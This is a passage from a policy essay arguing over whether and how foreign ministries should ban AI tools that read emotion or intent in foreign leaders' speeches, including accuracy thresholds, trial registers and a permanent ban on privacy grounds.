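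The objection that human readers may be no better is harder to answer, since software now matches them on many tests. An ambassador can at least ask another question and see how the counterpart responds, which is a reason to treat a human reading differently but not to trust it much. To be consistent, a ministry that excluded the software would also stop its analysts from presenting their own impressions of a televised speech as findings.

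Nobody can verify that a foreign intelligence service obeys a ban. This is a strong objection to relying on a pledge, but a much weaker one to an internal rule, whose main purpose is to protect a government's own analysis. A ministry can inspect its own contracts and computer logs, and editors can ask where a claim came from. Some analysts will still consult an AI assistant on a private phone, and inspectors won't catch most of them.

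General-purpose models make that easy. They may also describe a speaker as "visibly frustrated" when an official has asked only for a summary of a press conference. Officials could reduce this problem by giving the model a transcript instead of the video. A rule about evidence restricts what an assessment may rely on, so it can apply even when officials have access to the technology. However, it can't stop an analyst from being influenced by a remark that the assessment leaves out.

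### A permanent ban or one that can lapse

The remaining objection is that accuracy may improve. The tools have already improved, at least at matching what observers see, so a rule that assumed they would always fail would be badly designed. A ministry could write a rule that lapses when the tools meet a stated accuracy threshold.

A better threshold than matching human raters would be success in the kind of forecasting trial described earlier, in which analysts with the readings have to beat analysts who only watched the video. A second team with no stake in the product would then have to repeat the result on different countries. Matching human raters would not be enough, because models already do so on some tests and it doesn't show what a leader will do.

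The ministry would also need a register of every trial. A useless tool with a 5% chance of passing each trial by luck has a 51% chance of passing at least once if its vendor tries 14 times.

Approval would also need an expiry date. Vendors update their models, and leaders who learn that a tool works will train themselves to mislead it, so tests done before adoption will tend to overstate how useful the tool is later. A successful trial on trade negotiators would not justify using the tool on a president in a military crisis.

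A permanent ban would be simpler to explain, and easier to put in a pledge because the parties would not have to agree on the evidence. It would also spare testers pressure from officials who wanted the tool. But if the ban rested only on the tools' errors, officials would have little reason to respect it once those errors were gone. Privacy is the argument for a ban that does not weaken as the tools improve. A ministry could make the ban permanent where that argument is strongest, for interpreters, junior officials and inferences about anyone's health. It could let the ban lapse for what heads of government and ministers show in public, if the evidence ever justified that.

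A ban that expired automatically after, say, five years would be riskier than one that lasted until the tools met an evidence threshold. Supporters of an expiring ban would have to prove repeatedly that the tools were unreliable, which would be hard because wrong readings of foreign leaders seldom come to light. A threshold would instead require the people who want to use the tools to show that they work.
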